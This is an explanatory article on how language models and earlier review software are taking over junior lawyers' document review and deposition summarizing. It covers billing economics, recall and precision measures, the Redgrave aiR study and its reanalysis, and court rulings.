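# AI and junior legal work: document review, deposition summaries and the training they provided

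## What junior lawyers do and how their work is paid for

Law firms give much of the reading, sorting, summarizing and first drafting in a legal matter to their least experienced people. Some are students, either interns on short placements or summer associates, who spend a paid summer at a firm, usually as a trial for a permanent job. Paralegals don't have a law license and work under a lawyer's supervision. Junior associates are lawyers in roughly their first three years at a firm. Firms also hire contract lawyers by the project, often only to read documents. Clients have long paid for most of this work by the hour, and the people who did it learned part of their trade from it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work in minutes.

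Most of the work arises in one of two settings, a lawsuit or a business deal.

### A lawsuit from complaint to trial

Suppose a supermarket chain sues the manufacturer of its refrigeration equipment in a US federal court after the equipment fails. According to the U.S. Courts public guide *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff begins by filing a complaint with the court and serving a copy on the defendant. The complaint describes the harm, how the defendant caused it and why the court has power to hear the case. A partner, one of the owners of the chain's law firm, decides what to allege. A junior associate researches the law behind each claim and drafts parts of the complaint. An intern may check the citations, and a paralegal files the finished version.

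If the judge does not dismiss the case early, it moves into discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and information. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, allow discovery of anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. Whether a request is proportionate depends on factors such as the money at stake, the parties' resources and the burden of the search. The supermarket chain might ask for every email about compressor tests over three years. The manufacturer's law firm then collects perhaps several hundred thousand emails, test reports and chat messages from its client, and somebody has to decide which ones to hand over.

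In document review, the reviewer opens each document and makes up to three decisions about it. The first is whether it is responsive, meaning that it falls within what the other side has asked for and is entitled to receive. The second is whether it is privileged, meaning protected from disclosure, for example as confidential advice from a lawyer. The third is whether it matters enough for the trial team to see. An engineer's email to a colleague about a cracked valve is responsive. If the same engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the company is liable for the valve, that email is also responsive, but the firm withholds it because it is privileged.

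Under Rule 26, a party that withholds documents as privileged must expressly claim the privilege and describe each document well enough for the opponent to judge the claim, without revealing the protected content. Junior associates and paralegals compile these descriptions into a privilege log. If a party produces a privileged document by mistake, it can demand it back. The opponent must then return, set aside or destroy the document and stop using it until the judge has ruled, but may already have read it.

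In large cases, contract lawyers often do the first round of document review. The labor-law blog OnLabor describes them as licensed lawyers hired for a single project, usually through staffing agencies. Some have sued large firms for overtime pay, disputing the firms' position that this review counts as practicing law. Associates check samples of the contract lawyers' decisions, settle doubtful privilege questions and write up the important documents for the partner, often as a chronology. The firm remains responsible for the work. A lawyer on the case must sign every discovery response to certify that it rests on a reasonable inquiry, even if contract lawyers or software did the reading.

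The documents help the lawyers decide whom to question. A deposition is the sworn questioning of a witness before trial, which a court reporter transcribes word for word. Under Rule 30, each side may take ten depositions without asking the court, each normally limited to one day of seven hours, so the two sides together can produce up to 140 hours of testimony within these limits. A junior associate gathers the exhibits and drafts an outline of topics, and a senior lawyer usually asks the questions. Afterwards, an associate or a paralegal reads the transcript and writes a deposition summary that gives the page and line of each important answer. These references are useful at trial, where Rule 32 allows a party to use a deposition to contradict what the witness says, and a lawyer in the middle of a cross-examination has only seconds to find the passage.

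Before trial, either side may ask for summary judgment, which U.S. Courts describes as a request that the judge decide some or all of the issues on the written briefs. Junior associates draft sections of those briefs and cite a document or a line of testimony for each factual statement. Many cases settle around this point. If a case does not settle, each side must list its witnesses, exhibits and the deposition passages it plans to use at least 30 days before trial. Paralegals then handle exhibits, take notes and review trial transcripts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*.

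Accounts differ on how much trial work junior associates get to do. The New York firm Simpson Thacher tells recruits in *What Junior Associates Do* that its junior litigators take the lead at trials and hearings in smaller matters and in pro bono cases, which the firm handles free of charge. Todd Heffner, a partner at Smith, Gambrell & Russell, told a legal technology conference that few associates get into a courtroom before their eighth year, and that those who do go along to a trial mainly sit in the hotel preparing material for the senior lawyers who will argue the case (Engelland, 2026, *Move over, “Death of the billable hour”*). The two accounts are compatible because Simpson Thacher is describing small cases, and juniors on large ones mostly read and write.

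### A company purchase from first offer to signing

Suppose a pump manufacturer makes a provisional offer to buy a smaller competitor. The seller asks for a nondisclosure agreement before opening its files. Checking that agreement is typical junior work. Hotshot's *Private M&A Deal*, a mock transaction for training associates, assigns it to juniors, along with the review of the target company's contracts. Changes to the main purchase agreement go to associates with a few more years of experience.

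Contract review is part of due diligence. The University of Texas School of Law's student guide *Mergers & Acquisitions* defines due diligence as the investigation of a target company before a deal, covering its contracts, finances, liabilities and legal risks. The seller puts its records in an online data room, where a junior associate on the buyer's side might read 300 customer contracts, looking for a handful of clauses. One is a change-of-control clause, which lets a customer end the contract if the company gets a new owner. The associate produces a table or memo that lists each contract, what the relevant clauses provide and whether anyone needs to act on them. In very large deals, a firm may bring in paralegals or lawyers on temporary contracts for the first reading.

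What the lawyers find in due diligence directly affects the negotiations. Above the Law's *10 Things to Know About Corporate M&A Practice* (2017) describes the buyer's lawyers investigating and drafting at the same time early on, then revising the documents to deal with problems found in due diligence. If the target's largest customer can leave on a change of control, the buyer may insist on that customer's written consent, or offer less.

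The purchase agreement sets the price and conditions of the sale and usually includes an indemnification clause, under which one party promises to compensate the other for certain losses that surface later. It also contains representations and warranties, which are the seller's statements of fact about the business. The seller lists exceptions to these statements in disclosure schedules, and junior lawyers on the seller's side collect the information for them. The associate in Vault's *A Day in the Life* writes to a client's controller at 6:20 p.m. to request information for the schedule. Half an hour later, the other side's lawyer sends more due diligence questions.

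The parties commit to the deal at signing. Ownership passes at closing, which may come weeks or months later, once they have met the conditions. Junior associates draft the supporting papers for both events (board resolutions, officers' certificates and a checklist of what is still missing), and paralegals collect the signature pages.

### Hours, leverage and promotion

Each person on such a matter records working time, commonly in units of six minutes, and the firm multiplies the hours by a rate that rises with seniority. Thomson Reuters' *The $1,000 Barrier* puts rates at the 100 largest US firms above $1,000 an hour, against an average of about $600 at other firms. Firms that act in bankruptcies have to disclose their rates to the court, and Above the Law's *RAISES!!!* (2026) found that even second-year associates at Davis Polk were billing $1,410 an hour in the Spirit Airlines case. Some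 clients negotiate fixed fees instead. Commentators have predicted the end of hourly billing since the 1990s, but Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) found firms and clients still locked into hourly arrangements despite heavy spending on AI.

Firms do not charge for every hour they record. Before a bill goes out, a partner reviews it and removes time the client would refuse to pay for, such as the extra hours on a memo that took six hours instead of two. These deductions, called write-downs, fall heavily on juniors, who are slow because they are new. LawNext's *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026), which summarizes the Thomson Reuters report, reports an average realization rate of 85.6% for associates. This is the share of the value of their recorded time that becomes revenue, so about one dollar in seven goes unpaid.

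Even so, associates are profitable, and firms multiply the profit through leverage, the number of associates and other fee-earners per partner. In a hypothetical example, an associate who records 1,800 hours at $600 an hour generates $1.08 million of time, of which the firm collects about $924,000 at the average realization rate. Three such associates working for one partner bring in about $2.8 million. After their salaries of $225,000 each, about $2.1 million remains for bonuses, rent, support staff, insurance and the partners' profit.

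The National Association for Law Placement (NALP) tracks the first jobs of American law graduates. *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports that the $225,000 salary used in that example accounted for 34.4% of all law-firm salaries in that class, mostly at large firms. Milbank raised its starting salary to $235,000 in June 2026, and Cravath followed in November. *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate* (Henderson, 2026) gives the new market scale as $235,000 for first-year lawyers up to $455,000 for senior associates, before bonuses.

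Most new lawyers earn far less than this. Half of the salaries the class reported to NALP, across all kinds of employer, were between $60,000 and $100,000, and Gray and Taylor warn that large firms report more completely than others, which makes the high peak look bigger than it is. The median in firms of ten lawyers or fewer was $84,000. The economics of leverage therefore apply best to large firms, since a two-lawyer divorce practice has no pyramid of associates. The other people who do routine work cost even less. The median paralegal earned $61,010 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and an advertisement from the staffing agency Robert Half offered document review lawyers $32 to $35 an hour.

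Large firms recruit mainly through their summer programs. Students spend about ten weeks at the firm, usually after the second of three years of law school, and most who do acceptable work leave with an offer of a permanent job. Vault's *Simpson Thacher & Bartlett LLP* lists summer pay of $4,326 a week, the same weekly rate as a first-year lawyer's $225,000 salary. Students also do some of a lawyer's work. One participant quoted in Vault's *Summer Program Stats* described getting tasks that junior associates would ordinarily perform.

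After that the associate moves up a pay step each year. Around the eighth to tenth year, the firm makes the associate a partner, finds them a salaried senior post or hints that it is time to leave. Most associates leave, because a firm with three associates per partner cannot promote them all and keep that ratio. Simpson Thacher, which has between 2,000 and 2,500 lawyers, named 59 partners in 2026. Those who leave go to companies' legal departments, government or other firms, and take their training with them.

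Most American states do not require practical training before licensing a lawyer. A graduate who passes the bar examination and a character check gets a full license, and any practical training after that is left to the employer. England and Wales require two years of qualifying work experience to become a solicitor, which many candidates complete as trainees rotating through the departments of a single firm. Canadian graduates generally complete articling, a period of supervised work under an experienced lawyer that lasts about eight to twelve months, depending on the province. Trainees in both systems do much the same reading and drafting as American juniors, and firms can bill clients for it, but regulators require the period as training.

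### Revenue and training from the same hours

Junior work has always served two purposes, billing and training, as the Houston law professor Nik Guggenberger told the news site Axios for its article *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*. The supermarket's lawyers paid an associate to read the manufacturer's emails because the case required it. If the associate also learned how engineers write about a defect they are worried about, the firm gained that knowledge at no visible cost. Engelland describes the same two purposes but says the training happens "in theory", and the caution is fair, since nobody bills a client for what an associate learned.

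AI reduces the hours that both purposes depend on. Barclay Blair, who leads AI innovation at the law firm DLA Piper, told the conference that due diligence on some types of financial contracts now takes two hours instead of 15 to 20. At $600 an hour, that cuts the value of the work from between $9,000 and $12,000, before write-downs, to $1,200. The junior associate also spends 13 to 18 fewer hours reading contracts.

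The Thomson Reuters report argues, in a passage LawNext quotes, that AI can take over the inefficient part of associates' work without reducing the revenue firms collect, because firms already write off a good part of associates' time. Those write-offs are about 14% of the value of associates' time, whereas Blair's example is a cut of nearly 90%. The example covers only some contracts at one firm, but if savings of that size spread to much of the work, firms that bill by the hour would lose revenue. Cutting only the written-off hours could still reduce training, because an associate can learn as much from an hour the firm writes off as from one the client pays for. If associates no longer do this work, firms and regulators will have to find out how much it taught them, what else could teach the same skills, and who would pay for the training once clients no longer do.

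## How software took over document review

The lawyers for the refrigeration manufacturer in the supermarket's lawsuit have several hundred thousand documents to sort. They can have people read all of them, or have people read some while a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) learns from their decisions and chooses what they read next. They can also write instructions for a language model and have it label every document. A US judge first approved the use of classifiers in 2012, and in 2026 another let a company rely on a language model for the final decisions. Each change has left less reading for contract lawyers and junior associates.

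### People reading everything

A manual review starts with a review protocol, the written instructions on what counts as responsive in the case. Senior lawyers put a lot of work into it. According to *Beyond the Bar*, an early test of language models in a live case, a protocol can run from a few pages to dozens. The reviewers study it and then code each document by recording whether it is responsive and whether it is privileged. Associates then check a sample of their work.

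Everlaw's *A Sprint to the Finish*, a planning guide from a company that sells review software, uses a starting estimate of 60 documents per reviewer per hour and says that long or complicated documents may take more than a minute each. At 60 an hour, 300,000 documents would take 5,000 hours, or about six weeks for 24 people working 35 hours a week.

Lawyers often use keyword searches to narrow down the documents before review, but these searches can miss many relevant ones. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which skilled paralegals searched a case file until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. People don't always use the words a searcher expects. For example, an engineer worried about a valve may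 never write "defect".

### Recall, precision and overlap

The 75% and 20% in that study refer to recall, the usual measure of how complete a review is. Precision is the share of the documents reviewers marked as responsive that are actually responsive.

- Recall = responsive documents found ÷ all responsive documents
- Precision = responsive documents found ÷ all documents marked responsive

Suppose a collection contains 500 responsive documents. The reviewers mark 600 documents as responsive and are right about 400 of them. Recall is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, and precision is 400 ÷ 600, or 67%. If recall is low, the opponent doesn't get evidence it is entitled to. If precision is low, the client hands over material it could have kept, or pays people to weed it out. Marking more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers often combine the two in a score called F1:

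- F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

A review with 40% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 48%.

These formulas assume that somebody knows which documents are really responsive. In practice, a senior lawyer reads a sample and the researchers treat that lawyer's decisions as correct. Another senior lawyer would have decided many of them differently. Researchers measure the agreement between two reviewers by their overlap, also known as the Jaccard index:

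- Overlap = documents both reviewers marked responsive ÷ documents at least one of them marked responsive

In Grossman and Cormack's example, one reviewer marks documents W, X, Y and Z, and the other marks V, W and X. They agree on two documents out of five, so the overlap is 40%.

Real reviewers often do worse than this. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two professional teams re-review 5,000 documents from a Justice Department inquiry into the merger of Verizon and MCI. From their data, Grossman and Cormack calculated an overlap of 28% between the two teams, and of about 16% between each team and the documents the company had originally handed over. People do not fully agree with themselves either. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that when an archivist judged the same documents twice, his decisions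 overlapped by 60% to 81%.

A review team's score can depend heavily on whose decisions count as correct. One of the two teams in the Verizon study had 77% recall and 61% precision when a senior Verizon lawyer settled its disagreements with the other team. The same team's decisions had 49% recall and 20% precision when the original production counted as correct. Recall figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same documents and the same standard for correctness.

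### A classifier that learns from each decision

In technology-assisted review, software trained on human decisions ranks or classifies the documents. The most widely used form is probably continuous active learning, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by an association of e-discovery specialists. It works like this:

1. Reviewers code some documents to start the training.
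2. The software looks for patterns that separate the responsive documents from the others, and scores every unread document by how likely it is to be responsive. If "valve" and "fatigue" appear mostly in responsive documents, other documents with those words get higher scores.
3. The highest-scoring documents go to the front of the reviewers' queue.
4. The reviewers code them, and the software retrains on the new decisions and scores the rest again.
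5. When few of the documents in the queue turn out to be responsive, the lawyers stop and check a sample of the documents nobody has read.

A person still reads every document before the firm hands it over, except for attachments and other items that belong with a responsive document. Contract lawyers and associates divide the reading as they do in a manual review, but they have less to read because part of the collection is never opened.

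The best-known evidence for this kind of review came from a contest run by a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes how eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for material responsive to seven requests in an invented securities-fraud case. A senior lawyer decided what counted as responsive to each request, and teams could normally consult that lawyer for up to ten hours. Law students and professional reviewers coded samples to check the results, and teams could appeal to the senior lawyer if they thought a reviewer had made a mistake. The organizers threw out all 501 documents coded by one reviewer who had badly misunderstood the assignment.

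Using software did not guarantee good results. The teams submitted 24 sets of documents, and only six reached an F1 of 70%. The University of Waterloo in Canada produced four of the six, and H5, a San Francisco search firm, produced one. On a request about the destruction of documents, H5 found 76% of the responsive emails with 84% precision. Another company found 31% with 8% precision on the same request.

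Waterloo's team used active learning software that its members had first developed to filter spam. For each request, people read about 14,400 of some 836,000 emails and attachments, or less than 2%, in about 30 hours. For most of that reading, they spent about three seconds per document and recorded each decision with one keystroke.

Grossman, then a lawyer at a New York firm, and Cormack, a computer scientist at Waterloo, compared the entries from Waterloo and H5 with the coding by the law students and professional reviewers. They concluded in their 2011 paper that the two teams had done better than those reviewers would have done by reading the entire collection. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's title might suggest, because the two teams were the strongest of eleven. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry, and Grossman was the senior lawyer who decided what counted as responsive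 to the request H5 worked on.

The appeals may also have helped the two teams. On one request, Waterloo appealed 95% of its disagreements with the reviewers and won nearly all of them, but if a team and a reviewer made the same mistake, it would never reach the senior lawyer. Hedin and colleagues found that teams that appealed more gained more, and pointed out that a team that understood the senior lawyer's views would do well both in the search and on appeal. Still, the contest showed that a good team with software could find most of the evidence while reading very little of the collection, and that human reviewers made many mistakes.

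Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, had commented on a draft of the paper. In 2012 he issued the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He later joined the law firm DLA Piper, where he summarized the ruling in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck 2026). He wrote that it allowed lawyers to use the method in suitable large cases if their process was reasonable and had proper quality control. According to *Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns 2014), at least eight reported decisions had cited the 2011 paper by 2014. Grossman and Cormack's list of citations to their work includes an Irish High Court case in which an expert witness relied on the paper.

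### A language model with written instructions

A lawyer instructs a language model with a prompt, a written explanation of the case and of what counts as responsive, rather than with thousands of coded examples. *Beyond the Bar* noted that lawyers already write very similar instructions for human reviewers, called a review protocol, and tested whether GPT-4 could work from one.

The lawyer first runs the prompt on a sample of documents, reads the results and revises the prompt to correct the model's mistakes. This may take several rounds. The model then goes through the whole collection and gives each document a label, such as "responsive" or "marginal", with its reasons and citations to the text. Finally, people check samples of the labels. On its blog, Relativity, which sells a language-model tool called aiR for Review, advises firms to settle which documents belong in the collection before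 testing starts. If the client finds another 40,000 emails a month later, the earlier sample may not represent them, and the lawyers may have to test again.

In this method, people write the prompt, study the mistakes it produces and check samples. They may also read the documents the model flags, but the method doesn't require it. A badly worded prompt can do more damage than a careless reviewer because the model applies the same wrong definition to the whole collection.

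Winston & Strawn reported in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) that it had found no court ruling that this use of a language model was reasonable. Six months later, a judge issued a decision in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a proposed class action in California. LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would select documents with 25 keyword searches, use aiR to decide which were responsive, and have people check samples. The plaintiffs wanted aiR to review everything held by 19 employees. They also asked for the tool's error rates and the number of people checking its work. The judge refused both requests. The plaintiffs had not shown that the searches were deficient, and running aiR on everything would have meant processing several terabytes of data.

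Peck describes this as the first federal ruling to accept a language model for final decisions on responsiveness, but adds that nobody had challenged this use. In *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), Davies, Wenzel and Guruli expect courts to treat language models as another form of technology-assisted review, and advise parties who want performance figures to negotiate for them before discovery begins. In another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties did agree on rules specifically for generative AI, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). When writing *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, Berger knew of only one judgment on the subject in England and Wales, *Gormsen v. Meta* (2025), which permitted AI review with strict human checks but did not require parties to use it.

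The LinkedIn ruling settles little about accuracy, because the judge did not have to decide how many responsive documents aiR would miss and the plaintiffs never received the figures. A case study published a few weeks earlier did measure accuracy.

### The Redgrave case study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents, which came from a public archive of records from the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. One review used aiR. In the other, 24 contract lawyers worked with Relativity's older active learning software. *Results Are In*, a summary by Keeling, one of the study's authors, explains that the test for responsiveness was deliberately difficult. A document about opioid sales counted only if it also contained evidence that the company had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them.

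An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review, and found 73 responsive ones. The published percentages correspond to these counts in the sample:

| | Language model | Active learning with contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Of these, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
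| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

The language model found 17 more of the 73 responsive documents than the contract lawyers' review did, but it also marked as responsive 160 documents that the expert considered nonresponsive, compared with 73 for the lawyers' review. The margins of error are wide because the sample contained so few responsive documents. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 78% to 94% for the language model and 52% to 75% for the lawyers' review, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals for precision are 23% to 35% and 30% to 48%, and that difference is less certain.

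Keeling attributes the low precision of both reviews partly to the small share of responsive documents in the collection. This can't be the whole explanation, because Waterloo's 2009 entries had a precision of 69% to 91% on requests for which at most about 1.5% of the emails were responsive. Those requests were easier, however, including one about football and gambling.

The expert also made mistakes. After the blind review, he looked again at 151 documents that aiR had marked responsive and he had not, this time with aiR's reasons in front of him. He changed ten to responsive and, according to *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's analysis for a legal technology publication, another six to "borderline". By his revised standard, he had missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

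Keeling presents these changes as evidence that the tool can help an expert find what he has overlooked. Cameron is right that the study can't settle whether the reasons were correct or only persuasive, because no second expert checked them. The expert kept his original decision on 135 of the 151 documents, so he wasn't simply deferring to the software. But nobody tested whether the tool could also have led him to reverse his decision on some of the 73 documents he had marked responsive.

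### Why the two recall figures are not comparable

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who then published a reanalysis. Their main objection is that the two recall figures describe different tasks. The language model's decisions were final, so the 88% covers every document it marked. The 64% covers only documents that the active learning software selected and a contract lawyer then marked responsive.

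Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same final decision-maker for both tools. When the contract lawyers decided, recall was 59.5% for the language model and 64% for active learning. When the software decided, it was 88% for the language model and 97% for active learning.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the active learning software had put 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, in front of the reviewers. If the firm had handed them all over, roughly nine in ten would have been nonresponsive by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the cost of using the software this way would probably be disproportionate.

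Still, the older process missed responsive documents in the sample mainly because the contract lawyers rejected them. The software had selected about 71 of the 73 responsive documents, but the lawyers marked only 47 of them responsive. They had therefore read and rejected about 24 of the 26 missed documents.

The expert also rejected 61% of the documents the contract lawyers had marked responsive. The overlap between them was 32%, within the range earlier studies found for professional reviewers, so the contract lawyers were not unusually bad. They understood a difficult legal test differently from the expert, and the person who wrote the prompt may have understood it more as he did.

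Redgrave's comparison is still relevant to a firm that wants to replace its contract lawyers, because the firm would be choosing between these two processes. But the reanalysis found a different reason for most of the gap, which was how people had applied the test. Better instructions or closer supervision might have narrowed it.

Cormack and Grossman also tested a version of active learning that needs much less human work. The software chooses a sample of 2,000 documents, learns from the contract lawyers' decisions on them and classifies the rest. Its results matched the language model's to within the margin of error. At the cutoff the software chose, its overlap with the expert was 36%, slightly higher than the overlap for the contract lawyers whose decisions it had learned from. This is possible because software that learns a general pattern from many decisions may not repeat every mistake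 in them.

One result in the same comparison favored the language model. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents aiR had labeled "responsive" or "highly responsive", leaving out the doubtful categories, its overlap with the expert rose from 28% to 42%, the highest of any method tested. Some of this may be luck, since the sample had 73 responsive documents, but it is a reason to read their conclusion as a rough tie rather than as evidence that the older software was better.

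Everyone involved had something to gain. Cormack and Grossman developed the active learning methods they tested against aiR, and they ran their test on decisions people had already made, not in a live case. Relativity sells aiR, published Keeling's summary on its blog and uses the study in its marketing. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) calls the company a neutral participant, but Cimplifi supplied the contract lawyers and sells AI-assisted review. Sensibly, it did not tell the reviewers that they were part of a study. Redgrave let critics examine its data but has kept its prompts confidential.

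The study covers only one case, one team of reviewers and one set of prompts. Its 45,004 documents were not randomly selected from the archive of 1.4 million. Opioid litigation has also received heavy press coverage, and a language model may well have learned about the subject from news articles in its training data. Cormack and Grossman warn that the results may not carry over to cases without such publicity.

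### From documents to hours

Keeling reports that the contract lawyers spent about 1,123 hours on their review over seven business days, while the aiR review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises this as a 98% reduction in review hours.

The 18 hours do not seem to include time for people to read the documents that aiR marked responsive, although Keeling expects firms to send such documents to people for possible review. The contract lawyers read about 31 documents an hour if their 1,123 hours covered only the 34,409 documents the software selected, or about 40 an hour if the hours also covered the remaining 10,595, which the team coded later. Judging by the sample, aiR marked about 10,000 documents responsive. At the contract lawyers' speed, reading them all would take between 250 and 330 hours, so the total saving would be around 70%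 to 75%.

The same speeds show what Cormack and Grossman's 2,000 decisions would save:

| Reading speed | 34,409 decisions | 2,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 documents an hour | about 1,120 hours | about 65 hours |
| 40 documents an hour | 860 hours | 50 hours |
| 60 documents an hour (Everlaw's planning figure) | 573 hours | 33 hours |

In each case, the smaller task cuts the reading by 94%. Like the 18 hours for aiR, this figure excludes any later human reading of the documents the software marks.

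The software for this dates from about 2016, when Cormack and Grossman published the method. Their test took seconds to run on an ordinary computer once the documents had been converted into a form the software could use. Much of the reading that junior lawyers are now losing to language models was therefore already unnecessary, at least technically. Many lawyers kept people reviewing documents because they believed, as Grossman and Cormack had observed in 2011, that having a lawyer read every document was the easiest approach to defend in court. The LinkedIn ruling may weaken this belief.

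aiR needed fewer human hours than the 2,000 decisions would, but they were the hours of a lawyer who could write and test prompts. Its price is also hard to compare, since Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for use beyond a subscription's allowance. Some firms combine the two kinds of software. HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid Generative AI +Technology-Assisted Review Workflows to Reduce Review Populations* describes a collection of nearly 900,000 documents in which the older software cut the language model's share of the work by more than 90%. HaystackID reports 96% recall and 90% precision, but this is a vendor's account of its own project.

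### Privilege review and the errors that remain

These figures don't cover privilege, which is often harder to judge. An email from the manufacturer's in-house lawyer may contain confidential legal advice or just the date of a meeting. The answer can depend on who the recipients are and why they were asking, which the email may not show. If the software misses a privileged document, the opponent may read it before the firm can demand it back. If it marks too many documents as privileged, the firm has to check them or risk withholding evidence without good reason.

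Relativity's separate tool for privilege therefore favors recall over precision. A lawyer who tried it reports in Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) that it made a broad first selection of potentially privileged documents, which people then had to check. It also sorted documents into categories, which helped the lawyer decide what to check first, but its written reasons were less useful and the lawyer did not rely on them much. For now, this leaves junior lawyers and paralegals with more work reviewing documents for privilege than for responsiveness.

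Checks on whether a review has found enough can also be unreliable. In active learning, lawyers often test only an elusion sample, which is drawn from the documents nobody has read. In the Redgrave study, the contract lawyers' review had a recall of 100% by this test but 64% by the expert's sample. The test missed the responsive documents that the contract lawyers had read and wrongly rejected, because it covered only unread ones. The software had also treated each of these rejections as correct and learned from it.

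The *Elusion Illusion* article gives a hypothetical example of how large the error can be. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as responsive, reject 750,000, and leave another 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are responsive, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Further samples then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked responsive are, and that 300,000 of the rejected documents are responsive. True recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. But judges in two large cases, over sexual assaults in Uber rides and over insulin prices, have also required samples from all three groups.

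Keyword searches run before the review can hide further losses. If the searches keep half of the responsive documents and the software then finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%, although the software scores 70%. The same applies to language models. LinkedIn used 25 such searches before aiR reviewed any documents. Some of these losses may become easier to detect because the opponent can use AI too. Forrest suggests using it to look for gaps in the dates of a witness's emails, reports that other documents mention but nobody has produced, and privilege log entries that do not name a lawyer.

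## How language models summarize depositions and other legal files

Document review software sorts each document into one of a few categories, while a tool that summarizes depositions has to shorten a day of questions and answers without changing what the witness meant. A full day can produce 300 pages of transcript, usually with 25 numbered lines per page. A partner preparing for trial, an associate drafting a brief and a client deciding whether to settle all need to know what the witness admitted, but they may not have time to read the whole transcript.

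Deposition summaries usually take one of three forms. Clio's *AI Deposition Summary Tool*, a guide from a company that sells software to law firms, describes the page-and-line summary as a table with two columns, one for the content of the testimony and one for its page and line numbers. It follows the order of the transcript. A topic summary collects everything about one subject, such as valve testing, from across the transcript. A summary by date, or chronology, lists events in the order they happened, so lawyers can compare the testimony with emails from the same weeks.

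None of these is very short. Rev, a transcription company that sells AI summaries, says its own are a tenth to a fifth as long as the transcript, which would be 30 to 60 pages in this case.

### From transcript to summary

Products differ, but a careful tool might process the 300 pages like this:

1. Software converts the transcript into text and records the page, line and speaker for everything in it. This is harder than it sounds if the transcript is a scan, especially one with several transcript pages on each sheet.
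2. It splits the text into sections of perhaps ten or fifteen pages. The sections overlap slightly, so that no answer loses its question. Many current models can take in 300 pages at once, but splitting makes it easier to confirm that the tool has covered every page.
3. A language model goes through each section and extracts the testimony that matters, with the exact words and any qualification the witness added.
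4. The model groups the extracts by topic or date, which should bring two passages on the same subject together even if they are 100 pages apart.
5. It drafts the summary from the grouped extracts.
6. Ordinary software finds each extract in the transcript again and attaches its page and line numbers to the statement in the summary.

Some tools draft first and then look for supporting passages, or write the text and citations together. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) chose to find the quotes first, verify them, and then write. They cite earlier experiments in which this order led to fewer unsupported statements and better citations.

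Rev guarantees that its page and line citations are 100% accurate, because a mechanical process produces them without AI. The guarantee covers only where a citation points, so the sentence beside it can still misstate what the witness meant.

### Three errors in an invented deposition

The following testimony is invented. In a supermarket's lawsuit over its refrigeration equipment, the supermarket's lawyer questions a test engineer from the manufacturer. At page 112, lines 4 to 6, the lawyer asks, "So by March the company knew these valves were cracking?" The engineer replies at lines 7 to 9, "I can't speak for the company. I saw one cracked valve, I think in March." At page 241, lines 15 to 17, after looking at an email, the engineer says, "I told you March before. It was May."

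A tool could go wrong in at least three ways:

| Statement in the summary | Lines cited | Error | What a reviewer finds in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knew by March that the valves were cracking. | 112:4–6 | The tool treated the lawyer's question as testimony. | These lines contain only the question, and the engineer declined to agree with it. |
| The engineer saw a cracked valve in March. | 112:8–9 | The tool dropped a hedge. | The engineer said "I think in March". |
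| The engineer thinks the cracked valve appeared in March. | 112:8–9 | The tool missed a later correction. | The cited lines support the statement, but 241:15–17 changes the month to May. |

A reviewer who opens the cited lines will catch the first two errors within seconds. The third is more dangerous because the citation is correct and the summary keeps the hedge. In a complete page-and-line summary, the correction has its own entry for page 241, and a reviewer who reads every entry will see that the two dates conflict. In a topic summary that cites only page 112, the reviewer has to search the transcript for other passages about the same valve.

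The correction may not even be in the transcript. Under Rule 30, if the witness or a party asks in time, the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript and can submit a signed list of changes, known as an errata sheet. Those changes can make an earlier summary wrong. LezDo TechMed's *Deposition Summary Accuracy Trends Litigation Support Teams Should Watch* (2026), a vendor's guide, mentions errata and supplemental transcripts among the things teams have to watch for.

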